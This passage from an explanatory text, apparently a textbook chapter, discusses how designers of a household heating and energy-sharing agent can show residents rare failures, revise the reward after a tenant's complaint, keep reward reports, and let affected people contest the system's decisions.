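In Rani and colleagues' study, people were good at matching a specification to a video, but every relevant fact was visible on the screen. In a real flat, a video or chart of a pleasant evening doesn't show the bill, the strain on the battery, or the neighbour who went without. Alongside the behaviour, the designer should show the coldest hour in each flat, every household's bill, and each time the reserve ran low, rather than averages for the whole street.

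Measurements alone aren't enough either, as the near-collisions in He and Dragan's study show. A resident may notice that the heating keeps switching on and off and wakes her baby, which nobody thought to measure. She needs to see or experience some of the behaviour as well as read the measurements.

If something goes wrong on one evening in 100, a resident who sees five random evenings has a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who lives with the system for 30 evenings has a 26% chance. To catch such rare problems, the designer should search a long simulation for the worst evenings on each measure and show them to the resident. The designer should also show her a few random evenings, labelled as random, so that she can see how typical the bad ones are.

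Simulations have to be very long to support a claim about rare events. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For the residents who accept one power cut in ten years, the engineers would need about 11,000 simulated evenings without a cut. Even then, the result would hold only if the simulator models the causes of power cuts accurately.

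### Revising the reward

Suppose the agent has learned from the reward built on the resident's swing weights, which subtracts 0.0125 for each cold evening hour, 0.006 for each euro and 0.001 for each kilowatt-hour from the national grid. In January another tenant complains that her flat is freezing at breakfast. The designer could handle this in six steps:

1. **Record the complaint** in her own words, with the measurements, before anyone decides what caused it. Her flat was at 16°C from six to eight in the morning.
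2. **Find the responsible term.** Heating the flat for those two hours would have cost €0.80, all from the micro-grid, so it would have scored −0.0048. Leaving it cold scored 0, because the reward counts cold hours only in the evening.
3. **Change that term.** If cold morning hours also count 0.0125 each, the cold morning scores −0.025 and heating is better.
4. **Retrain the agent,** more than once, because a single run can be lucky.
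5. **Rerun the old cases,** meaning every earlier complaint and every evening on which the residents have given a verdict.
6. **Test the result on unseen cases** that nobody has used to design or revise the reward.

The second step is a version of Knox and colleagues' check for loopholes, in which the designer compares the score for what happened with the score for the same case without the bad behaviour. This also shows when the reward is not at fault. If heating the flat had scored higher than leaving it cold, the agent would have learned badly or the boiler would be broken, and changing the reward would add a second fault. When the reward is a graph of arguments, the designer can look up which arguments survived that morning, as with the hoarding agent.

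In the third step, it is safer to change how the reward counts the cold hours when somebody is at home than to give the agent points for switching the heating on at six. Those points would reward a method rather than the result, and the agent would go on heating the flat while the tenant was on holiday unless someone added an exception. Only the tenant can say whether a cold hour at breakfast is as bad as one in the evening.

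Rerunning old cases matters because a correction for one person can hurt another. Two more hours of heating every morning cost about €24 a month. If a family on a prepaid meter had asked in December for the lowest possible bill, their case would now fail. The designer could then let each household choose its own weight for mornings. If the change affected how households share a shortage, all of them would have to agree to it.

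Unseen cases stop being useful tests once the designer has used them to choose or revise a reward. A reward that fails on 10% of evenings has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 test evenings. If the engineers try ten such rewards on the same 20 evenings, and the rewards fail independently, the chance that at least one passes them all is 73%. Practitioners overfit their rewards to a learning algorithm in much the same way. Once a test evening has led to a revision, the designer needs to count it among the old cases and replace it with a new one.

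Knox and colleagues warn against tuning a reward by trial and error, but make an exception for changes that follow from a better understanding of what the task requires. By this standard, the tenant's complaint is a good reason to revise the reward, while an engineer's discovery that the agent learns faster without the morning term is not.

### Keeping a record

After a few rounds of revision, people may forget why a cold hour counts 0.0125. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that, and what they expect to happen. The designers update it while the system is in use. It is meant to supplement existing documents such as *model cards*, which describe a trained model at one moment.

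A single description isn't enough because a system can change its own surroundings, and the same reward can then have different effects. Gilbert and colleagues mention navigation software that sent drivers through the Californian town of Los Gatos as a shortcut until the shortcut became congested. The household agents could cause a similar problem if they all charged their batteries in the cheapest hour, which would then stop being cheap.

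A reward report is therefore supposed to say what evidence would prove the designers' assumptions wrong. For the morning heating, an entry might read like this:

- **Change:** cold hours from six to eight now count, with a weight that each household chooses.
- **Reason:** one complaint in January, confirmed by the flat's thermometer.
- **Decided by:** the residents' meeting, after the engineers had shown the effect on bills.
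- **Rejected alternative:** the same weight for everybody, because it failed the prepaid family's case.
- **Expected effect:** no household pays over €24 more a month.
- **Reopen if:** any bill rises by more than that, or the micro-grid runs short before eight.

The entry should also list the situations in which the residents tested the reward. Inverse reward design needs this list because an agent can be cautious in new situations only if it can identify which ones are new.

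Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reward reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. BlenderBot 3 was a working product, but the researchers wrote its report from outside Meta, so the example doesn't show a company using one to manage its own system. An earlier paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that reward reports will eventually help regulators certify systems, which would first require a standard format. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches the idea to students, which suggests some interest, but there seems to be no published case of a developer keeping such a report throughout a product's life.

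### The right to object

A record helps the tenant only if she can act on it. *Contestation* is a formal way for an affected person to object to a decision or to the rule behind it. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions that software makes without human involvement, but doesn't specify how. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) suggests a procedure based on formal argument.

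They begin by distinguishing explanations from justifications. A bank might truthfully explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age, but anti-discrimination law may not allow that reason. To justify the refusal, the bank has to show that it followed rules it is entitled to apply. Similarly, "the reward was higher with your heating off" explains why your flat is cold but doesn't justify leaving it cold.

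The procedure is a dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the organisation. Suppose the agent turned a tenant's heating down during a shortage. The company's representative starts by claiming that this was right. The tenant denies it, so the representative has to give a reason, such as that the tenant had already used more than her share. The tenant can dispute the facts, for example by showing that the meter reading belongs to the flat next door, or accept them and offer a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion, such as that the residents had agreed to protect anyone over 75. The two sides take turns until one has no sufficiently strong argument left. If the company runs out first, the appeal succeeds, and the company may then have a duty to correct the decision.

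Dignum and colleagues list further grounds for an appeal, including unfairness, a misapplied rule and a similar case that went the other way. The procedure uses only the inputs, the outputs and the rules that should have applied, so the tenant doesn't need to see inside the software. But she does need evidence. She can't point to a similar case if the company won't tell her how it treated her neighbours, and telling her everything would violate their privacy. An independent auditor could make the comparison for her.

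The result also depends on which arguments count as stronger. In the proposal, unsupported claims are the weakest, recorded facts are the strongest, and the order of the rest depends on the context. A company that set this order could decide most appeals in its own favour in advance. It could also leave "nobody asked us" off the list of permitted arguments. Dignum and colleagues accept that people may need to be able to challenge the list itself.

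An appeal normally corrects one decision, while an audit can lead to changes in the algorithm for everyone. The designer should connect the two by treating each successful appeal as a complaint in the revision procedure. If three tenants win on the same ground, the fault is probably in the reward, and a fourth tenant appealing on that ground shouldn't have to argue her case from the beginning.

Loizos Michael, one of Dignum's co-authors, and Christodoulos Ioannou have built a prototype of an automated arbitrator for such dialogues. Dignum and colleagues say their proposal still needs development and testing, and they report no case of anyone using it to challenge a real decision. A residents' association could start with something much simpler, such as a named person at the company who has to answer every complaint in writing, and a right to make the engineers rerun the morning in question.
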